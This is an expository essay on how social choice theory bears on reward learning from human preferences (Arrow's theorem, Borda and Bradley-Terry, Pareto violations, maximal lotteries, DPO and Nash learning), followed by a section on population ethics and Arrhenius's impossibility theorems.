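Consider a rule that takes one ranking of the options from each voter and returns a collective ranking. Two of Arrow's five conditions are the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which only the voters' rankings of two options may affect how the group ranks them. The other three are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
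- Collective rationality: the collective ranking is complete and transitive.
- No dictatorship: there is no voter whose preferences the collective ranking always follows.

If there are at least three options and finitely many voters, no rule satisfies all five (with infinitely many voters, some rules do).

Majority voting on each pair of answers can produce circular preferences, known as a Condorcet cycle, even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

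A reward model gives each answer a number, so it cannot produce a cycle and must violate one of Arrow's other four conditions. One of these, unrestricted domain, allows voters to hold any ranking. Restricting the rankings can prevent cycles. For example, majority voting produces none if everyone places the options on one line and likes them less the further they lie from a personal favourite. Reward models describe each answer by a list of features, which can also restrict the possible rankings. But *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy) shows that this happens only when there are many answers compared with features, and the lists often have hundreds of entries. With just three answers, annotators can normally hold any of the six rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies.

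*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls such theorems "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for training, because a prompt has far more possible answers than a ballot has candidates, and the model changes as the data come in. A language model also samples answers from a probability distribution instead of producing a ranking. These differences matter for some of the proposed repairs. Standard reward learning stays within Arrow's framework and gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives.

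### Reward learning as a Borda count

In the eighteenth century, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule in which each voter's ranking gives an option one point for every rival placed below it, and the option with the most points wins. Bradley-Terry, the standard method of reward learning, ranks answers in the same order as Borda's rule if annotators compare every pair equally often and each answer can receive any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

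Let *P*(*y*, *z*) be the share of annotators who prefer answer *y* to answer *z*. Training looks for the scores *r* that minimise the loss

*L*(*r*) = −Σ *P*(*y*, *z*) log σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers. The proof takes three steps:

1. If one raises *r*(*y*) slightly, the loss changes at the rate Σ [σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − *P*(*y*, *z*)], summed over the rivals *z*.
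2. At the minimum this rate is zero, so Σ *P*(*y*, *z*) = Σ σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)). The left side is *y*'s Borda score divided by the number of annotators.
3. Add ½ to both sides, as if *y* had also tied with itself. The right side is now *f*(*r*(*y*)), where *f*(*t*) is the sum of σ(*t* − *r*(*z*)) over all the answers. This function is the same for every *y*, and it rises with *t*. So one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

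The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite scores. It has none if the answers split into two groups and nobody prefers any answer in the second group to any in the first, because pushing the two groups' scores further apart then always improves the fit. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) reports that the loss does have a finite minimum for 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of rankings in CoVal, a real dataset published by OpenAI.

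Borda's rule satisfies the Pareto principle because if every annotator prefers *y* to *z*, each gives *y* at least one more point than *z*. The rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics complain that this rewards blandness.

### A copy with a spelling mistake

Suppose five annotators judge two answers. Three prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so the fitted score of A is about 0.41 higher. Now add a third answer, C, which is B with a spelling mistake. Everyone ranks it just below B. Three annotators now have the ranking A, B, C and two have B, C, A:

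| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

B now wins. Solving the equations in step 2 puts B's score about 0.31 above A's and C's about 1.24 below A's. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, so the result violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also conflicts with majority rule, since three of the five annotators still rank A first.

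Further training can turn this small gap into a large one. In the idealised case, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(β*r), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the answers start out equally likely and β is 5, the model gives A 88 per cent of the time before C enters the data and B 82 per cent of the time afterwards. Language models produce many near-copies of their most common answers, so how often an answer turns up in the sample can affect its score.

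Annotators could also exploit the rule. Suppose instead that C is a poor answer that all five honestly rank last. Then A scores 8, B scores 7 and C scores 0. If the two annotators who favour B falsely rank C above A, the scores become 6, 7 and 2, and B wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists such strategic labelling among the weaknesses that training on human feedback is likely to inherit from voting.

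Many developers avoid some of this unintentionally. According to Halpern and colleagues, they often reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before training. With full data, this ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. A comes first because it wins both its contests. But a three-to-two vote now counts as much as a five-to-zero vote, and all the answers tie in a three-way cycle.

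### When the reward must cover unseen answers

A deployed reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so training cannot fit a separate score for each answer. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) introduced a framework for this case called linear social choice. It describes each answer by a list of numbers, called features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and training chooses the weights. Each annotator also ranks answers by a weighted sum of the features, with personal weights that the developer does not know.

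The restriction can be severe. If three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a weighted sum can rank them only in that order or in reverse, so it can never put the middle one first.

Ge and colleagues prove that in this framework Bradley-Terry training can violate even the Pareto principle. For some sets of answers and annotators, the best-fitting reward ranks one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second. The result covers a broad family of loss functions, so switching to another standard loss does not help. The same examples violate pairwise majority consistency. Under this axiom, if the majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking that some choice of weights can produce, the reward must produce that ranking.

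A small example in Hollender and Kraiczy's *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* shows how this can happen. With numbers filled in, it has one annotator and three answers with two features each: *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0, 0) and *c* = (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator gives the features weights of 0.1 and 1, so the answers are worth 0.1, 0 and 0.009, and the annotator ranks them *a*, *c*, *b*.

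The reward fitted to these comparisons has two weights, whose squares must add up to 1. Weights in the annotator's proportions get every comparison right, but they put *a* only about 0.1 ahead of *b* and *c*, and the Bradley-Terry loss is lower when a correct lead is larger. Moving all the weight to the first feature increases *a*'s lead to about 1 and cuts the loss on each of its two comparisons from roughly 0.65 to 0.31. This also puts *b* above *c*, but by so little that the mistake adds only about 0.01 to the loss. The best fit therefore contradicts the only annotator on *b* and *c*.

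Without the limit, training could scale up the annotator's own weights until every comparison was correct and confident. But when several annotators disagree, the best weights stay small even without it, because a large gap between two scores fits the data badly whenever some annotators prefer the lower-scoring answer.

The failure requires enough answers relative to the number of features. If the number of answers is at most the number of features plus one, and the answers do not line up in some special way, weighted sums of the features can produce any scores. Training then reproduces the Borda ranking, which satisfies the Pareto principle. Real collections of answers are usually much larger than that.

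Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the collective ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that some choice of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests. However, even if the rule gives two groups of annotators the same ranking, it can give a different one when the groups are pooled. It also requires every annotator's ranking to be one that a weighted sum can produce, and unlike ordinary training, it does not minimise a loss. The rule cannot be simplified to use only the direction of each majority, because Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that does so violates the Pareto principle.

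### Principles as voters

Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that when a company trains a model on a written constitution, each principle can act as a voter that ranks answers by how well they comply with it. The Pareto principle applies only when voters are unanimous, which is rare among hundreds of people but common among three voters such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Violating the Pareto principle then means giving a higher reward to an answer that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another.

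On this reading, anonymity and majority rule lose much of their appeal, because there is no obvious reason to give principles equal votes or to let helpfulness and honesty outvote harmlessness two to one. The Pareto principle keeps its appeal only if the list of principles covers everything that matters. If the list leaves out brevity, for example, an answer that does better on all three principles may still be worse because it is too long.

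Hollender and Kraiczy show that making the reward model more flexible does not by itself solve the problem. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree *d*, they construct three voters and *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 answers (112 at degree 10) for which the best-fitting polynomial reverses a unanimous preference. They prove a similar result for neural networks with bounded weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

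Changing the data works better. The difference between two answers' features is a vector. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards satisfy the Pareto principle if the vectors in the data have equal length and cover all directions evenly, and at least two voters have different directions. The theorem covers Bradley-Terry and many similar losses.

The proof is geometric. With such even data and weights of a given length, each voter's part of the loss depends only on the angle between the learned weights and the voter's own. Suppose the learned weights reversed a preference that all the voters share. Rotating them towards the direction of that preference would bring them closer to every voter's weights and lower every part of the loss, so the original weights were not the best fit.

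Covering all directions evenly is not enough if the lengths vary. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. It is also unclear whether developers should even out the coverage, since some kinds of comparison may be common because they matter more to users.

Pairwise majority consistency fails even when data coverage is perfectly uniform. The ICLR 2026 abstract stated that uniform coverage would restore "the axiomatic guarantees", but the revised paper proves this only for the Pareto principle. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that pairwise majority consistency is desirable here. If 51 per cent of the votes point in one direction and 49 per cent in another, the axiom requires the reward to follow the first group entirely, and a shift of two points in the vote would flip the result. A compromise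 between the two directions may be better.

Richer features can expose preferences that no single reward can match. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) consider a cycle of three answers in which two thirds of annotators prefer each answer to the next. To match these shares, a reward would have to fall by log 2 at each of the three steps and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. Features too coarse to tell two of the answers apart hide the cycle, but they also hide a real difference in what people prefer. Dong and colleagues split the error of any reward into a part due to lost distinctions, which shrinks as features are added, and a part due to disagreements that no single score can fit, which tends to grow.

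In their experiments, the total error was often lowest with a medium number of features, but this isn't a reason to leave features out. A reward doesn't have to depend on an extra feature, so adding one never worsens the best possible fit. The rise in error must come from restrictions on the reward or from how it was trained.

### How often real rewards break the axioms

Nasipuri and colleagues tested linear rewards on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups of people to discuss. In each of 2,710 elections, five people ranked four machine-written statements. Each sample in the experiment contained 500 elections, with 2,000 statements, and each statement was described by 768 features. Bradley-Terry training reversed 2.24 per cent of the unanimous preferences and 22.71 per cent of the majority preferences.

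Nasipuri and colleagues also measure how much a linear reward must change to satisfy the axioms. They add a separate correction to each answer's weighted sum and look for the smallest total correction that removes every violation. (Where the majority preferences form a cycle, they drop enough preferences to break it.) A solution always exists, but the corrections don't carry over to new answers. Only the weighted sum can be deployed, and without the corrections it may still violate the axioms.

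They therefore added a penalty for each comparison that the weighted sum gets wrong. This cut the reversals to 0.44 per cent of unanimous preferences and 1.72 per cent of majority preferences. So most of the violations under Bradley-Terry training were avoidable, even with the same features. However, these rates come from the same rankings that the method was fitted to, and with 768 weights to adjust, it could do less well on new statements.

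### Repairs and their costs

One way to fix the problem of near-copies is to give them less weight. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, whose work Halpern and colleagues describe, weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the sample. Ten versions of one answer therefore split a single region. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a sufficiently close copy barely changes the other answers' scores.

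This would not put A ahead of B in the example with the spelling mistake. If A has half the total weight and B and C have a quarter each, B's lead over A only shrinks from 0.31 to about 0.11. The proof assumes that people are almost evenly split between answers that are almost identical, but all five annotators prefer B to its misspelt copy. Someone also has to decide how to measure closeness, and two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close on one measure and far apart on another.

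Another approach replaces the single score with a maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over answers. When one answer is drawn from it and another from any other distribution, annotators prefer the first at least as often as the second, on average. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. In the example it picks A, with or without C. In the three-way cycle it gives each answer a probability of one third.

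Maximal lotteries have a strong axiomatic case. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) considers two axioms. Population consistency requires that a result that two groups would each accept stays acceptable when the groups merge. Cloning consistency requires that adding a clone of one option leaves the chances of unrelated options unchanged. No deterministic rule satisfies both. Among rules whose probabilities are ordinary fractions, only maximal lotteries satisfy both along with a weak form of the requirement that an option that beats all others must win. However, Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies, no matter how close, can still change the lottery.

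Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a whole language model. It treats training as a game between two models, where each is rewarded when people prefer its answer to the other's. The goal is a model that no opponent can beat on average. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the result for a single prompt is a maximal lottery.

Nash learning also has a welfare advantage. Comparisons reveal welfare only partially, because they do not record how strongly anyone feels. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang on how bad the outcome can be. It assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that annotators choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, where η measures how reliably they pick the answer they prefer. For large η, the Borda winner can deliver 1/η of the best achievable total utility or less. Nash learning guarantees about 2/η,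 and no other rule that uses the same anonymous comparisons can guarantee more. At η = 20, Nash learning guarantees roughly 10 per cent of the best total, while the Borda winner can deliver 5 per cent or less.

But if 60 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, a maximal lottery picks that answer every time, and the minority gets no share. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes training that reflects the size of each group instead.

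Maximal lotteries can also violate monotonicity, the axiom that gaining support should never lower an answer's probability. Suppose 60 per cent prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C and 60 per cent prefer C to A. Each answer gets a probability of one third. If support for A over B rises to 70 per cent and nothing else changes, the probabilities of A and B fall to 25 per cent each and C's rises to 50 per cent.

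### From the reward to the model

Most of these results concern the reward, but users only use the trained model, and a reward that satisfies the Pareto principle need not produce a model that does. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, and A's reward is higher by 1. If the original model gave B nine times out of ten, training with β = 1 raises A's share from 10 to only about 23 per cent, so the model still usually gives the answer that everyone thinks is worse.

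Holliday and colleagues therefore apply axioms to the final model. They treat a training method as a voting rule with two inputs, the original model's probabilities and the annotators' preferences. They study Nash learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that fits a language model to comparisons without training a separate reward model. In their idealised setting, DPO multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on the answer's Bradley-Terry score.

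DPO always satisfies monotonicity. Nash learning satisfies it only if the penalty for drifting from the original model is strong enough. A developer who weakens the penalty to follow annotators more closely may therefore lose the guarantee. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) also cautions that adding a penalty can change which axioms an equilibrium satisfies.

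A different weakness of DPO is that adding an annotator who ranks an answer first can lower that answer's probability, and adding one who ranks it last can raise it. A standard randomised version of Borda's rule has neither problem. So Bradley-Terry and Borda agree on the order of the answers but not on their probabilities.

The two methods also differ in whether the order of training stages matters. DPO gives the same result whichever batch of annotators it trains on first, because each batch just multiplies the probabilities by its own factors. With Nash learning the order can matter, so a company that trains on safety comparisons before helpfulness comparisons might end up with a different model than if it had reversed the order.

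*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines how a deployed model affects each person. It assumes that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of features and that the developer knows the mix of choices the model will face. One can then calculate how much of each feature the model's choices deliver on average, compared with choosing at random. These amounts determine how much each person gains or loses, so a planner can use them to maximise total utility while limiting the harm to any individual or group.

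In the same framework, the developer can remove the incentive to lie about preferences by picking one person at random and deploying that person's ideal model. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce the average effects of this lottery to any desired accuracy. The drawback is that the lottery never chooses an answer that is everyone's close second, even if it would have been the best compromise.

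All these proofs simplify the learner. In a real language model, training on one answer also changes the probability of others with a similar meaning. Holliday and colleagues leave out these connections so that any odd behaviour must come from the way the method combines preferences. More data or better optimisation would not remove that cause, although in a real model the connections might hide its effects or make them worse.

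In the proofs about restricted rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy choose the size of the polynomial or network first and then construct answers on which it fails. This shows that minimising the loss does not guarantee the Pareto principle, but not that a given company's reward model, which may adjust its features during training, reverses unanimous preferences about the answers its users see. The favourable theorems are no easier to apply to actual products, since real comparisons are sparse and do not cover all directions evenly.

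A developer can measure violations of unanimity directly by having several annotators judge each pair of responses and counting how many of the unanimous pairs the reward model, and then the finished model, rank the other way. Each pair needs several judgements because a single annotator's choice is unanimous by default, and reversing it could just as well correct a careless click.

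## Can any ranking of possible populations satisfy our strongest convictions?

Harsanyi's theorem and the voting axioms concern ways of combining the preferences of a fixed group of people, but many large decisions change who will exist. Which children a couple has depends on when they conceive, so a policy on childcare, housing or energy affects who is alive a century later, and how many. The Pareto principle gives little guidance here, because most people who live under one policy would never exist under the other, and so have no level of welfare there to compare. To compare the policies, a planner needs a ranking of whole populations, including populations of different sizes.

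The same comparison can arise in software. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of a system that helps a health service divide up doctors' time, laboratory tests and money. Any rule it follows will trade off the length of some lives against the quality of others and against people's chances of having children.

Welfare here is measured over a whole life. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, lives at 1, 2 or 3 are barely worth living, and a life at 100 is excellent. The total view ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, so it puts a million people at 1 (a total of 1,000,000) above 1,000 people at 100 (a total of 100,000). On this view, any population of excellent lives is worse than some larger population in which every life is barely worth living. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion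 in 1984, and described such lives as containing little besides potatoes and muzak. Henry Sidgwick had already noticed it in 1874, as Arrhenius notes in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*.

### The mere addition paradox

Someone who finds the conclusion repugnant can give up the total view, but Parfit found another argument for the same conclusion that does not start from adding up welfare. Its steps are easiest to follow with small numbers. The numbers used here are ten times those in an ethics handout from Pomona College (2021).

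Imagine a population of 100 people at welfare 10. Adding another 100 people at 4 doesn't seem to make things worse, since the first 100 lose nothing and the new lives are worth living. Moving all 200 people to 8 then looks like an improvement, because it raises the total from 1,400 to 1,600, raises the average from 7 to 8, and removes the inequality. It seems to follow that 200 people at 8 are better than 100 people at 10.

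This step can be repeated. Each round doubles the population and cuts everyone's welfare by a fifth. After ten rounds, every one of which looked acceptable, there are 102,400 people, each with a welfare of about 1.1.

Critics attack the addition step. It puts a badly off group alongside a well-off one, which an egalitarian may count as a loss. According to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, Parfit himself had doubts about cases where the extra people are much worse off than the rest. Arrhenius therefore replaced mere addition with a step that is harder to reject, in which the original people also gain.

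### Arrhenius's simplest theorem

Arrhenius has proved six impossibility theorems about populations. The simplest has a proof of three lines in Thomas, *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. It uses four conditions:

- Quality: some population of equally excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living.
- Dominance Addition: if everyone in a population becomes better off, and extra people with lives worth living join them, the result is at least as good as the original.
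- Inequality Aversion: take any three welfare levels and any number of people at the highest. There is some number of people at the lowest level for which it would be at least as good if everybody, high and low, were at the middle level.
- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.

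Let A be a population of the kind that Quality requires. Say it has 1,000 people at 100 (if it takes more people or better lives, the argument runs the same way with larger numbers). The other three populations depend on a number N:

| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 |
| A+ | The same 1,000 people at 101, and N people at 1 |
| B | 1,000 + N people at 2 |
| B′ | 1,000 + N people at 3 |

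1. A+ is at least as good as A, by Dominance Addition. The original people have each gained a unit and the new lives are worth living.
2. B is at least as good as A+, by Inequality Aversion with the levels 101, 2 and 1. The condition guarantees that some N is large enough, and N is that number.
3. B′ is better than B, by Egalitarian Dominance.
4. By transitivity, B′ is better than A. But A is at least as good as B′, by Quality, because the lives in B′ are barely worth living. That is a contradiction.

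B′ is there to rule out ties. Without it, A, A+ and B could all be equally good, and the conditions would be consistent.

Arrhenius usually states Dominance Addition more cautiously, as the claim that the change does not make things worse. A contradiction still follows, because if A were at least as good as B′, it would be better than B and therefore better than A+, which the cautious version rules out. The proof also does not assume that every two populations are comparable.

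It does assume transitivity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists rejecting transitivity as one of eight responses. But a planner who rejected it and kept all four conditions would keep switching from one population to another and returning to the first, like the traveller who paid to swap cities.

Inequality Aversion is less demanding than it sounds, because a ranking violates it only if no number of people gaining at the bottom could make up for the losses at the top. If N is 99,000, the move from A+ to B takes 99 units of welfare from each of 1,000 people and gives one unit to each of 99,000 people, so total welfare stays the same. Someone who thinks a unit lost at the top matters ten thousand times as much as a unit gained at the bottom can set N at 990 million instead.

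### What each view gives up

With N set at 99,000, we can score the four populations on some familiar views. The average view divides total welfare by the number of people. The critical-level view, which Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson have defended, subtracts a fixed amount, here 5, from each person's welfare before adding up the results. Maximax, which hardly anyone holds, scores a population only by the welfare of its best-off person.

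| View | A | A+ | B | B′ | Condition rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | Quality |
| Average | 100 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Dominance Addition |
| Critical level of 5 | 95,000 | −300,000 | −300,000 | −200,000 | Dominance Addition |
| Maximax | 100 | 101 | 2 | 3 | Inequality Aversion |

No view in the table rejects Egalitarian Dominance, and it is hard to see why anyone would. All four conditions compare populations that are alike in everything except welfare, so one cannot object that the people who gain are criminals who deserve to do badly.

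The average and critical-level views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by ranking A+ far below A, although everyone in A would be better off in A+. (A critical level below 3 would not avoid it, because enough lives at 3 would then outweigh A.) Both views also lead to what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are bad for them than people whose lives are good. If we must add either 99,000 people at 1 or a single person at −100 to population A, the first option brings the average down to about 2 and the second only to 99.8, so adding the person at −100 is better on the average view. It is also better on the critical-level view, on which the 99,000 modestly good lives are a loss of 396,000 and the terrible one is a loss of 105. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, thought the name unfair because people who hold a critical-level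 view would regret the suffering too, but he could not see how the view could be true.

Rejecting the total view may also help less than people hope. Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that every way of ranking populations implies a close variant of the Repugnant Conclusion. On the average view, for example, if a world has 1,000 people at welfare −100, adding 1,000 people at 100 raises the average to 0, while adding a million people at 1 raises it to about 0.9. Adding the million lives barely worth living is therefore better on that view. Arguments like this make it easier to accept the Repugnant Conclusion itself, as R. M. Hare and Torbjörn Tännsjö have done.

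### A theorem without Dominance Addition

Defenders of the average and critical-level views can say that Dominance Addition was the mistake. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, derives a contradiction without it. A ranking must still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and must place one population above another of the same size if everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second. There are four further conditions:

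- It must avoid the Sadistic Conclusion.
- It must avoid the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, that a population with perfect equality can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still (the Addition Principle).
- For some number *q*, adding *q* excellent lives and one life slightly below zero is at least as good as adding *q* + 1 lives barely worth living (Minimal Non-Extreme Priority).

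Eckersley's informal version of the list instead has the Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, that every equal population with good lives is worse than some unequal population of the same size with lower average welfare. Arrhenius's proof needs more than avoiding this conclusion. It needs the condition that no equal population is worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

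The proof goes round another circle. Begin with A again, and compare four populations:

- W: A, *q* more excellent lives, and one life slightly below zero
- X: A and *q* + 1 people at 4
- Y: A and a much larger crowd at 3
- Z: as many people as in Y, all at 2

W is at least as good as X by Minimal Non-Extreme Priority. Y is better than Z because it is the same size and everyone in it is better off. If we avoid the Sadistic Conclusion, replacing the one unhappy person in W with a huge crowd at welfare level 1 gives a population at least as good as W. Moving everyone to level 2 then raises the average and removes the inequality, so the resulting population, Z, is at least as good as W.

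It remains to show that X is at least as good as Y. Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion requires A to be at least as good as a population the size of Y with everyone at 4. That population is at least as good as Y because it is equal and has a higher average, so A is at least as good as Y. If X were worse than Y, it would also be worse than A, so adding the people at 4 would have been bad. But then adding the larger crowd at 3 would have been at least as bad, so X could not be worse than Y. Z is therefore at least as good as W, W as X, and X as Y, yet Y is better than Z.

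Two attempted compromises had made such a theorem look avoidable. Yew-Kwang Ng's theory behaves like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. Arrhenius shows that it implies the Sadistic Conclusion. His example starts with one person at welfare 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a score of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94. Theodore Sider's formula instead gives full weight to the best-off person and less and less to each person below. If each weight is half the one before, two people at 10 score 10 + 5 = 15, but one at 16 and one at 2 score 16 + 1 = 17, even though the second pair has less total welfare and shares it unequally. For this reason, Sider did not endorse the formula.

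A ranking based only on the welfare of the worst-off person avoids all three unwelcome conclusions. It fails Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, because it lets no number of excellent lives make up for one life slightly below zero. Some philosophers don't consider this a flaw. Knutsson rejects the common view that every theory in this field has unacceptable implications, and traces the dispute to whether happiness can counterbalance other people's suffering. Someone who denies that it can has a principled reason to reject the priority condition. That denial doesn't help with Arrhenius's simplest theorem, though, since nobody in A, A+, B or B′ has a life that is bad overall.

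The proof from 2000 assumes a complete ranking. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) drops that assumption and also addresses people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view implies something worse, which Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It ranks 1,000 people at −100 together with 300,000 at 1 above 1,000 people at 100, because the totals are 200,000 and 100,000. Arrhenius replaces Quality with a condition that excludes such judgements. He replaces Dominance Addition with the claim that, for some number of terrible lives, adding any number of good lives would be at least as good as adding the terrible ones. His favoured theorem combines these two conditions with three other weak ones. Thomas found a mistake in the proof and could repair it only for a slightly weaker result. Thomas thinks the new conclusion is not much less repugnant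 than the old one, but adds that the difference is hard to understand.

### Haydn and the oyster

A more promising way out is to question how welfare levels relate to one another. Roger Crisp imagines a soul choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster, which consists of mild pleasure and can last as long as the soul likes. Each extra day makes the oyster's life a little better, yet many people would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster's lasted.

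If they are right, we need two numbers to describe a life, one for higher goods such as love, autonomy and achievement, and one for lower goods such as mild pleasure. We compare lives by their higher goods first and use lower goods only to break ties, just as we alphabetize words by their second letters only when their first letters match. Haydn's life might be (1, 0), and an oyster's life of 100 years (0, 100). To rank populations, we add up each number across all lives and compare the totals in the same order. This is a version of the total view, but it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because no number of oysters adds anything to the total for higher goods.

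This lexical view violates Inequality Aversion, but rejecting that condition is defensible because it implies that giving enough oysters one more year of life each would make up for turning 1,000 Haydns into oysters.

Arrhenius has a better argument for Inequality Aversion, which derives it from Non-Elitism, the condition that a slight loss to one of the best-off people can be made up for by raising enough of the worst-off to that person's new level. In A+, one person drops from 101 to 100 while some of the people at 1 rise to 100. The other 999 then drop in the same way, each offset by a fresh group. Everyone now at 100 drops to 99 by the same method, and the process continues until the whole population is at 2. Even if one person's rise always makes up for one person's drop, the number of people at the top doubles in each of the 99 rounds, so this route needs about 6 × 10³² people. Inequality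 Aversion requires only that the number be finite.

The derivation works only if a finite number of slight losses can lead from an excellent life to a poor one. Arrhenius calls this assumption Finite Fine-grainedness. It is false on the lexical view, because a slight loss affects only lower goods, and no series of such losses can turn an excellent life into a poor one. Someone who holds the lexical view can therefore accept Non-Elitism and still reject Inequality Aversion.

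Arrhenius finds the assumption hard to deny, because one can repeatedly shorten a life by a minute or add a minor pain. He also describes a life with sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering, which might be barely worth living although it contains all the best things. This is a problem for the lexical view, since it seems possible to add the suffering gradually. A defender has to answer that no quantity of minor pains could cancel Haydn's music, and that somewhere between minor pain and agony there is a step that is more than slight. It may be vague where that step falls, just as it is vague where a meaningful life begins. This answer is not absurd, but it makes the theorem depend on an unsettled question about what makes a life good.

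Introducing risk removes that dependence, because probabilities can change in arbitrarily small steps even if welfare cannot. Even if no number of slightly happier oysters makes up for the loss of one Haydn, it is much harder to believe that no number makes up for raising the chance of that loss by one in 10¹⁰⁰. A coin with that chance of heads, tossed a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, would almost certainly never have landed heads.

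Suppose that improving the lives of *m* oysters is enough to make up for each such increase in risk. After 10¹⁰⁰ rounds of raising the risk and improving another *m* oysters, the loss of Haydn is certain and a finite number of oysters are slightly happier. If each round leaves things at least as good as before, then by transitivity the end is at least as good as the beginning. The lexical view was meant to exclude this trade. Once such trades are acceptable, Inequality Aversion applies again and completes the cycle from A to B′. Replacing small losses with small risks in the same way rebuilds Arrhenius's other theorems.

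A defender of the lexical view can refuse the first round by holding that any risk to higher goods outweighs any gain in lower ones. That means never crossing a road to pick up any number of ten-dollar bills, if money buys only lower goods. Treating tiny risks as zero doesn't help, because then every round is acceptable and the risks add up to certainty over the rounds. A ranking of only certain outcomes would be useless to a government, which never knows exactly who will exist. The lexical view still escapes the original theorems, but it escapes the versions with risk only by requiring extraordinary caution.

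### Does the contradiction discredit moral judgement?

If betterness is transitive, at least one condition in each theorem must be false. Some philosophers fear that the theorems cast doubt on more than these conditions. *Impossible Ethics* (Moberger 2024) reports that Jeff McMahan regards these problems as the greatest challenge to the belief that there are moral facts. Arrhenius worries instead about moral knowledge. People have examined these convictions as carefully as any, so if the convictions conflict, perhaps no moral conviction deserves trust. Similarly, if someone showed that 1 + 1 = 2 contradicts 2 + 2 = 4, people would start to doubt the rest of arithmetic too.

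Moberger answers with the example of a lottery that has a trillion tickets and one winner. It is reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose. These beliefs cannot all be true, but each is extremely reliable. So a set of convictions can be inconsistent without being untrustworthy. Moberger also points out that one conviction may be less compelling than the others and rest on different considerations, in which case a person can drop it and keep the rest.

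The comparison with the lottery understates the problem, because the error there is only one in a trillion. In the simplest theorem, the four conditions and transitivity cannot all be true, so someone whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability can be at most 80 per cent sure of the five on average. That level of confidence is far from general scepticism about ethics, but it is also well below the confidence people have in the axioms of arithmetic.

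### Learning the ranking from people

The theorems apply to every complete, transitive ranking, even if a machine learned it from human choices and no developer wrote down any conditions. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, the machine infers what a person wants from what the person does. Eckersley argues that this does not avoid the theorems if the machine ends up with such a ranking, or with a score for each outcome, which produces one.

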